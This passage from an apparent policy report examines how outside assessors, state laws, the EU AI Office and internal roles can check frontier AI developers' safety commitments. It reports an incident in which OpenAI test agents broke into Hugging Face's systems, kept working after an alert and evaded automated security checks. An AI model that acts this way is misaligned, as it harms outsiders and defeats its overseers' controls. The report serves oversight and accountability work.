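Google DeepMind's plans also include a second kind of check. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council are to review and approve a response plan, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 plans. This applies even if the model is not heading for release.

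All these triggers depend on the developer's own estimate of what a model can do or how widely staff use it. That is a serious weakness because the estimate can be too low, as OpenAI's was for its prototype. A model that a few researchers are running and nobody yet thinks is dangerous could fail to trigger any of them. A simpler trigger, which requires no estimate, would be the first time anyone lets a model run code or use other tools.

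OpenAI's statements since the summer have moved in this direction. In September, Lehane wrote that the company had begun to monitor everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and to require an alignment test before more staff could use it. On September 28, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working towards full safety cases.

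The fullest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 describes the controls at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet, monitors all use of frontier models and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Before staff may use a model for everyday work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also gives it the public version's filters against misuse for weapons and hacking.

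OpenAI calls the move from research to everyday use a major change in risk. In everyday use, a model can reach the internet and the company's source code, internal systems and Slack messages. Isolation no longer offers much protection, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

This is much more specific than the 2025 framework, and an assessor could test several parts of it. The 35 seconds, for example, are easy to time, but they start when somebody gives the order. In September the agent kept working for hours after the alert because nobody had yet stopped it, so an assessor should time the whole interval from the alert to the halt.

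Other parts are looser. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but the published account doesn't require it to. More importantly, OpenAI's post describes its current practice, which the company can change without amending its framework. When the rewritten Preparedness Framework appears, readers can check whether OpenAI has turned these controls into commitments.

### Questions for an assessor

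Suppose an assessor has a week inside a developer. These questions would be a good use of it:

- Which models can staff run today, and when did each first run with tools? The list should include experimental versions, and the assessor should compare it with records of computer use. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported all work with the prototype's family shut down, and then they found another version, which they shut down on July 29.
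- Who compared each model with the framework's thresholds, and was that before or after staff began using it?
- Which safeguards were off, who agreed to that, and what replaced them? Switching off a filter for a hacking test is reasonable if the isolation is strong enough for a model without one.
- What did staff decide about alerts that did not lead to a halt? The decision of June 27 would appear only among these, so a sample of confirmed incidents would miss it.
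- After a halt, what did the company require before work could resume? If staff only had to repair the software, the company may be about to repeat July 7.
- When did anyone first know that a model had entered an outsider's systems, and when did the company tell the outsider?

An assessor can't answer most of these questions from documents alone, because a list of models will leave out any that whoever wrote it forgot. Talking to the people who run the tests helps, but outsiders have so far had few chances to do so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot in which staff from four organisations, including Apollo Research, work as "embedded assessors" at OpenAI.

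Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. For now, an OpenAI model in everyday internal use has access to more of the company's conversations than its assessors do.

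## Establishing who can inspect and what they can demand

OpenAI decides how much its embedded assessors may see. A public authority with legal powers would not need the company's agreement, so the lack of a regulator that can inspect might widen the gap between policy and practice. But "regulator" can mean an office that files reports or one that can halt a training run, so it helps to separate four powers: receiving documents, demanding more, entering and testing, and stopping work.

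Suppose again that a developer promised outside testers ten working days to attack its misuse filter and gave them six. An authority that only receives documents gets a report stating, truthfully, that outside experts tested the filter. If it can demand further records, it can ask for the timesheets and find the missing four days. If it can run its own tests, it can attack the filter through the same programming interface as paying customers, and may find weaknesses that the company's testers never looked for. It can hold up the release until the company has fixed them only if it has the power to stop work.

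An authority that can only receive documents may make matters worse. Suppose one developer tests its filter for ten days, finds six ways to get past it and reports them all. A second developer tests for two days, finds nothing and reports that. Officials who see only the reports will worry more about the first company, although it did the better work. The next year, the first company has a reason to test less, or to spend the money on making its report read better. A ban on false statements doesn't solve this, because everything in the second company's report was true.

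### What California receives

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies almost entirely on documents. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report on its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

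Those summaries may be the most useful part, because they can cover models that have no system card. But the state gets only a summary of the company's own assessment, and SB 53 gives officials no right to demand the full document. The public cannot get either one, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that fails to report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue. A lawsuit might harm a developer more than the fine, because the state's lawyers could then demand internal documents, but only the attorney general can bring one.

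The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required was an obvious candidate for an official finding. Ten months later, none appears to have settled it. The attorney general may have looked into the matter privately, but so far only OpenAI and its critics have publicly argued about what the framework's clause means.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

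SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one after interference with a model's weights and the other after a loss of control. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems fell far short of these thresholds.

The remaining kind is a closer match, covering a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this exclusion covers the sort of test OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking and the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer.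 According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies.

A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. OpenAI could answer that the agents put much less effort into avoiding humans, and that a break-in at one company does not show a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. The second point is strong. The lack of a reporting duty made little difference here, because OpenAI went public within two days of linking its agents to the break-in. A duty to report intrusions would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where officials waited months.

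On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had opposed an earlier California bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it.

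*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, who warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals but said they might be needed anyway. Applying the present $500 million threshold to the new duties would limit that problem. A bigger weakness is that the amendments, as reported, would have required monitoring without giving the state any way to check it.

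The request arrived in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted there was time to act on it. There is no sign that the amendments passed, but anyone relying on SB 53 should check the current code. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. That review does not include the definition of an incident.

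### What New York and Illinois will add

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that it happened. New York copied California's definition of an incident, so another case like the Hugging Face one would probably fall outside this law too.

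The new office will have somewhat more control over what it receives. A developer will need the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The office can also write rules and may consider requiring further reports, for example on what a company learned after an incident. Such rules would let it obtain more from all developers, though writing them is slower than asking one developer a question. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

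A separate New York bill would have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The present laws let companies write untestable commitments and then follow them, and minimum standards could make such commitments less common. The bill was in a Senate committee in May (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026).

Illinois has come closest of any state to requiring an inspection, but it assigns this to private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. Parts of it take effect in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and have a yearly independent audit begin in January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

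The Illinois General Assembly's text gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor must report material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the company may forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents.

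Illinois officials will see less than the auditor. The company must send them a redacted copy of the audit report and may still apply the redactions if they ask for access to the report, so these provisions give officials no power to read the redacted passages.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union is the exception. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet those duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

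The European Commission can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a company to reduce risks, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. An evaluation may include access to source code, according to Lawfare. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. Refusing to answer a request for information can by itself bring a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

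The Commission's AI Office has used its new powers gradually and prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and developers of the riskiest models got extra questions. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this remark as new in connection with specific incidents.

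*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. An authority that could only receive documents would have had to accept those. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered topics including security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking both how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

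All of this publicly known activity consists of asking questions. The Commission does not appear to have tested a model under its new powers yet. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and others urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

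The other limit matters most for internal models. Constantin reports lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. The Next Web's article on the missed signals explains that the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply once the model is on the market, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion never was. The Commission still has some authority. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the intrusion, was already on sale. But a company could reasonably contest a demand to test a research prototype.

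The table sets each law against the four powers. The entries for New York and Illinois describe powers that officials do not yet have.

| Law and start date | Receiving documents | Demanding more | Entering and testing | Stopping work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incidents within 15 days | Nothing specific; the attorney general can investigate and sue | No | No |
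| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Similar, with incidents within 72 hours | Office may add reporting duties by rule | No | Not on safety grounds; developers must file a disclosure statement to operate |
| Illinois SB 315, January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar, with incidents within 72 hours, plus a redacted audit report | Private auditor can; the state gets the redacted report | Auditor may review records on site | Not on safety grounds; developers must file a disclosure statement to operate |
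| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Risk documentation, notifications, serious incidents | Yes, with fines for refusal | Access to models and source code; no listed right to enter offices | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market; power over internal research is doubtful |

### Investigations under older laws

American officials can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face incident. They said that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve eleven categories of documents, including any concerns or recommendations about safeguards for model testing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

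These requests are for the right evidence. An employee's warning from June would show what people knew when they decided not to stop, while a framework only shows what the company said it would do.

In a letter, without an order, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it conducted them safely. Four days later, OpenAI announced that recent evaluations could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. If OpenAI had immediately stopped all such tests, it might have taken longer to learn that Astra was dangerous. An authority that can stop work needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish a dangerous activity from the test that reveals the danger, or at least to require better isolation before the test resumes.

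The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and compel testimony, so it could compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what the company's staff wrote to each other.

Deception law works fairly well against paper compliance because an investigator has to prove only that the company misled people about a safeguard, not that the safeguard was inadequate. It helps little when a framework is honest but weak, and investigators usually turn to it after somebody has noticed a problem. They can subpoena existing documents, but if nobody recorded why a test resumed, they must rely on what witnesses remember.

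### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation shows how all four powers work together. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at commercial nuclear plants, in offices that the plants must provide. Federal rules give inspectors the same immediate access that regular employees have, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

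These inspectors watch operators in the control room, observe tests of safety equipment, read the logs and walk through the plant to assess its condition. They also check whether the company has repaired the faults it recorded. They can compare the written procedure with the work itself, which nobody can do from a report. They answer to the commission, which can order a plant to shut down.

It is hard to measure how much resident inspectors improve safety. All American plants operate under the same system, so there is no comparison group without inspectors, and severe accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. The system has also failed badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to its thin inner lining. The damage had grown over several years while resident inspectors worked at the site. In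 late 2001, the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but then agreed to let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff made that decision largely to save the owner money.

Better evidence comes from a 2012 study in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, which examined safety inspections that California had assigned at random to ordinary workplaces. Inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injury claims than comparable ones that the state had not picked, with no detectable loss of jobs. This is good evidence that inspection can change what companies do about common hazards, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for rare catastrophes.

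Before OpenAI resumed the hacking tests in July 2026, an inspector with access to the incident messages could have asked what had changed in the agents' behaviour, rather than in the software. Asking that would not have required knowing how to train a model. The inspector might not have asked, since OpenAI's own staff had the same messages and more expertise, but would have had the advantage of being independent of the people who wanted the tests to continue.

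### Substitutes for an inspector

Government AI institutes already do some of an inspector's technical work, by agreement with the companies. For example, the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex, a test that reading OpenAI's documents could not have replaced. But the institute had no power to delay the release. A developer can also refuse access to the next model, or grant it too late for the results to affect the launch.

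Private reviews vary even more. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to one week in July, so their review excluded its earlier decisions. Anthropic's yearly third-party check of its procedures is valuable because it can catch broken commitments that outsiders would never see, but it would miss cases where Anthropic followed its procedures and they didn't work.

A yearly check is also infrequent for a company like Anthropic, which at its 2026 pace would launch about sixteen models between reviews. Its eleven-month lapse in filtering contractors' conversations could have begun after one review and ended before the next. A reviewer who looked only at current practice would miss such a lapse, but might find it by sampling records from the whole year.

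Strong evidence shows that it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied private auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants hired and paid their own auditors, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers had other auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

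Illinois has adopted only part of that remedy. It bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and may pick another next year. An auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. AI safety auditors may care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, because they are few and well known, but random assignment from an approved list would still be a cheap improvement once the list is long enough.

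### The case against inspection

At present the list would be short, because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work for developers or for the handful of organisations that developers already invite. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that delaying the audits until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. A government that hired inspectors now might take them from the teams doing the safety work. But much of an inspector's job is ordinary audit work, such as comparing a launch date with a test date or asking to see the approval for disabling a filter.

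Developers also worry, reasonably, about secrecy, because each person who can examine a model's weights or a list of its unfixed weaknesses is someone a spy could recruit or hack. That is a reason to let inspectors work on the company's premises and machines, as Illinois allows for auditors, and to limit what they can take away. Test dates and incident tickets would do little to help a thief steal a model, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them from inspectors.

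The hardest objection to answer is that inspections may become box-ticking. A nuclear inspector checks a plant against detailed technical specifications that change slowly. No comparable specification exists for a frontier model, so an inspector may end up counting signed forms, much as auditors of British chemical plants once counted fire extinguishers. Worse, a company might treat a clean inspection as proof of safety. An inspector who watches staff handle a real alert, or has an independent team attack a filter, is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Such inspections require time on site and permission to choose what to look at, which current American law does not give.

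### How far the description still holds

The United States still has no inspecting regulator. Officials receive documents and can demand more when they suspect a violation, but no public authority routinely inspects a frontier developer and tests its models by right. European Union law now lets a regulator demand evidence, evaluate a model and take it off the market. In practice, the EU still largely lacks an inspecting regulator, since the AI Office has mostly asked questions and its authority over unreleased models is disputed.

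It is harder to show that this absence has caused a particular gap. The clearest effect so far is in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where nobody with authority has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI kept its commitment. OpenAI could have misread its alerts in June with or without a regulator. An inspector might have shortened the time between those early signs and a proper response, but Davis-Besse is a reason not to assume so.

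An assessor should ask the company for every official request it has received in the past year, with the date, its answer and anything it withheld. The assessor should then compare what the company told California, the AI Office and its investors about the same model or incident. Each authority sees only part of the correspondence, so inconsistent answers can go unnoticed for a long time.

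## Identifying who carries out safety work and who can stop a model

Even a resident inspector cannot watch everything, but the people who do the work are present when somebody skips a step. In hazardous industries, some of them have a *frontline safety role*, which means they work where the hazard is, see whether colleagues apply the safeguards, and are allowed to stop the work. For example, operators in American nuclear control rooms hold individual licences from the regulator and can shut down the reactor if they think it is unsafe.

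Norway gives workers' representatives the power to stop dangerous work. Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, which applies offshore, lets the delegate demand that whoever is responsible for an operation halt it. The operation must stop immediately unless the delegate accepts an alternative measure. *Safety Representative*, a guide from the Norwegian labour inspectorate (Arbeidstilsynet), describes a similar role in other workplaces, for work that poses an immediate risk to life and health. Employees elect these representatives, who are not liable for what a stoppage costs the company. The power exists to protect the workforce, though, so a representative at an AI company could hardly use it to stop a model that might help someone outside the company build a weapon.

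### Whether workers use the power to stop

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, studied how workers decide to stop work. One of them spent three months at a water utility and went out with six crews that repaired burst mains and leaking pipes. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, not as a safety decision.

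Written procedures had less effect. A checklist could make a crew consider stopping, but it rarely led them to stop. If one crew could not follow a rule at a site, the next crew probably could not either, so handing over the job would not make it safer. The researchers suggest that a company can encourage workers to stop by giving them another way to complete the job that they can arrange themselves. They doubt that assertiveness training and policies declaring that anyone may stop work are the best support. The study was small and covered one company where handing over a job was easy, so its findings may not apply to work that is expensive to interrupt.

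Evidence from other workplaces is less encouraging. *Professional Mariner* quotes a manager at a marine transport company saying that everyone offshore in the Gulf of Mexico has authority to stop work, but that the policy is "often misunderstood". A speaker in the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018) said that workers there tended not to question authority. In *Highly Educated Immigrant Workers' Perspectives of Occupational Health and Safety*, a Canadian study, participants knew they could refuse unsafe work but seldom did, because they feared losing hours or their jobs.

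Judging by the water utility, a researcher who doubts that a hacking test is properly isolated will stop it more readily if it can be moved to a more secure system. If the only alternative is to cancel the test, stopping it means a colleague loses the results. An assessor reviewing a decision to let a test continue, like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on June 27, should therefore ask what other options the staff had.

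### Why frontier developers have few such jobs

AI development grew out of research, where the people who design an experiment usually also run it. Nobody needs a licence to start a training run. A policy team may write a commitment without ever seeing the work it covers. The researchers and engineers who have to carry it out are also trying to finish a model or launch a product. Executives usually make the final decision on a release.

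The difference is also reasonable because a reactor operator can see the hazard on the instruments, whereas much of the danger from an AI model appears only after release, when outsiders misuse it. A frontline role is better suited to dangers that staff can see, such as an unfinished test, a disabled filter or an agent that has reached the internet. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work after an unresolved urgent alert comes close to creating such a role for these cases.

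Companies' frameworks mostly describe authority at a higher level. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on governance, and their scores show which parts are missing.

| What a framework could provide | Result across the twelve companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | Nine scored 50% or more | 75% (six companies) |
| An executive risk officer | Median 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
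| A management committee for risk | Median 0% | 90% (G42) |
| A central team coordinating AI risk management | Median 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |
| People whose role is to challenge management | Seven scored 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | Seven scored 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |

Most companies explain how they will decide whether to proceed, but few give anyone the job of objecting. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing answers would have scored 75%, the widest gap in any part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest the gap is so wide because banks, airlines and nuclear plants already have such roles, so AI companies could adopt them without new science.

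A company may have an internal auditor whom its framework never mentions. It could also have an executive risk officer but no frontline safety role, since an executive may never see a test being run. The closest thing to a frontline role in these frameworks may be NVIDIA's "teams tasked with risk management that have the authority and expertise to intervene", but NVIDIA doesn't say who is on them.

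### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. But OpenAI's framework states that "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation." The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

OpenAI could answer that somebody has to take responsibility for the decision, and that a committee of its board can reverse it. That is a fair defence of letting executives reject the group's advice, but it is weaker when they decide without that advice. If executives reject a recommendation, an auditor can later compare it with their decision. If the group never took part, there may be nothing to compare, and the board committee may not know that there was anything to reverse. An auditor should ask for a list of the decisions made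 without the group, with the reasons.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more direct power. Under the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and overseeing how the company carried out the policy, including whether it had enough resources. The researchers could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them, and an officer who does both is partly checking their own work.

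In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A senior scientist can understand the evidence and is hard to ignore, which might not be true of a junior compliance officer. But the arrangement also makes one person responsible for both scientific progress and the limits on it. An auditor should check who holds the post now, what else that person is responsible for, and what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

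At Google DeepMind, Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### Counting safety staff

Headcounts are hard to use for judging a company's safety work because current, comparable figures are scarce. In Fortune (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described heavy losses among the company's researchers on *AGI safety*, the study of how to keep very capable future systems from causing catastrophe. The article named eight people, including co-founder John Schulman, who had left after the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of the "superalignment" team. These losses were serious, but a list of departures does not show how many people the company hired or who took over the work, and this one is more than two years old.

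In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies about their safety teams, and five responded. xAI did not, and the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. This is worrying, though xAI could have safety staff whom outsiders don't know about.

Job titles can mislead about who does safety work. A "safety researcher" may study future systems and have no part in the next launch, and an engineer on a product team may maintain the filter that stops people from getting help with a weapon. A company could double its safety headcount by hiring more such researchers and still have only one overworked person maintaining the filter.

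### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Team names raise the same problem. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) carried the same report.

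On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before first publishing the story.

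The two accounts are closer than they sound, because OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for particular risks. They differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. It matters more whether somebody still puts the separate findings together, because specialists who each looked at one ability could miss the danger of a model that is moderately good at both hacking and working alone. On OpenAI's account, Jain would be the obvious person to notice this. An assessor should ask who compiled the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group before July and who has compiled it since.

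Jain was probably fairly new to the job. On July 11, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began the same day. Nothing public suggests that the reorganisation contributed to the intrusion, but warnings can get lost during a change of management, so the handover notes would be worth reading.

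When a developer merges its safety and research teams, safety staff are more likely to hear about a strange result early because they work alongside researchers. But they also report to a manager who needs the research to succeed, which may make it harder for them to insist on a delay.

### Whether researchers are the front line

Developers can reply that they already have a front line, because their researchers run the tests, understand the models better than any inspector, and speak up readily. Some researchers do speak up. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a series of public resignations, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Sharma wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", though he did not say exactly why he was leaving. In September, Fortune (2026) covered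 the resignation of another Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the consequences of failures are growing more serious as the technology improves (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

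These people spoke publicly as they left, when they no longer had any power to stop a model. But resignations are a biased sample, because an employee whose objection delays a launch has less reason to resign, and the public may never hear about it. Speaking up inside these companies may work better than it appears from the news, but only internal records could show that.

The best-known recent dismissals are harder to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI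 itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believes the three were fired for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. Their letter to the company's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even well-intentioned ones, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge this case. It would help to see the written policy, the messages in question and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. Whoever is right, the researchers' fear that the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking is plausible, because an employee who does not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside reviewers as little as possible.

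### What protects someone who objects

Anthropic has made the strongest written promises on this subject, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for them. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's conduct can go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to impose *non-disparagement* terms (contract clauses against criticising the company) that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, it published an updated reporting policy with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option may prove the most useful addition, since someone who notices a shortened test will often be unsure whether it broke a rule.

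Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise that the company would not retaliate. The other eight companies scored 10% or less.

Checking a company's whistleblowing promises means reading the contracts that people sign when they join and leave, as well as the policy. Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

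Job security matters too. AI researchers can probably find new work more easily than the immigrant workers in the Canadian study. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, so some employees could lose a lot of money if their company dismissed them before their shares vested.

California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a disabled filter might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect reports to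 private evaluators such as METR, even when the company has hired them.

### Tracing a commitment to a person

An assessor can test this by choosing one commitment and finding the person who has to carry it out. Suppose again that a developer has promised to have outside testers attack its misuse filter for ten working days, and to fix every serious weakness before release. Somebody has to book the testers, read their findings and confirm that the engineers have fixed the problems.

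| What to establish | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| The job | The name of the person who signed off the last launch, and their job description | "The safety team handles that" |
| Time | Their calendar for those ten days and their other duties | They were covering two other launches |
| Information | The testers' full findings, and the date this person received them | They saw a summary after executives had approved the release |
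| Power to stop | Written authority to hold the launch, and records of its use | They can only ask the product manager for a delay |

The assessor should interview this person without a manager present and ask what they would do if the launch team wanted to release the model on day six. The assessor should then ask the product manager the same question separately. If one says the launch would wait and the other says the executives would decide, the company has not settled who can stop the launch.

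The assessor should also find out who can restart the work, since an engineer's power to halt a test has little effect if the test's owner can resume it an hour later.

An employee who has never formally stopped a launch may have had no reason to, or may not have dared. It is better to ask when the employee last postponed a test, moved it to a more secure system or asked for another day, and what happened next. Asking "When did you last stop work for safety reasons?" could miss useful cases, because employees may not think of these actions as safety, just as the water crews did not when they kept handing over jobs.

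## Using logs as proof that a policy was followed

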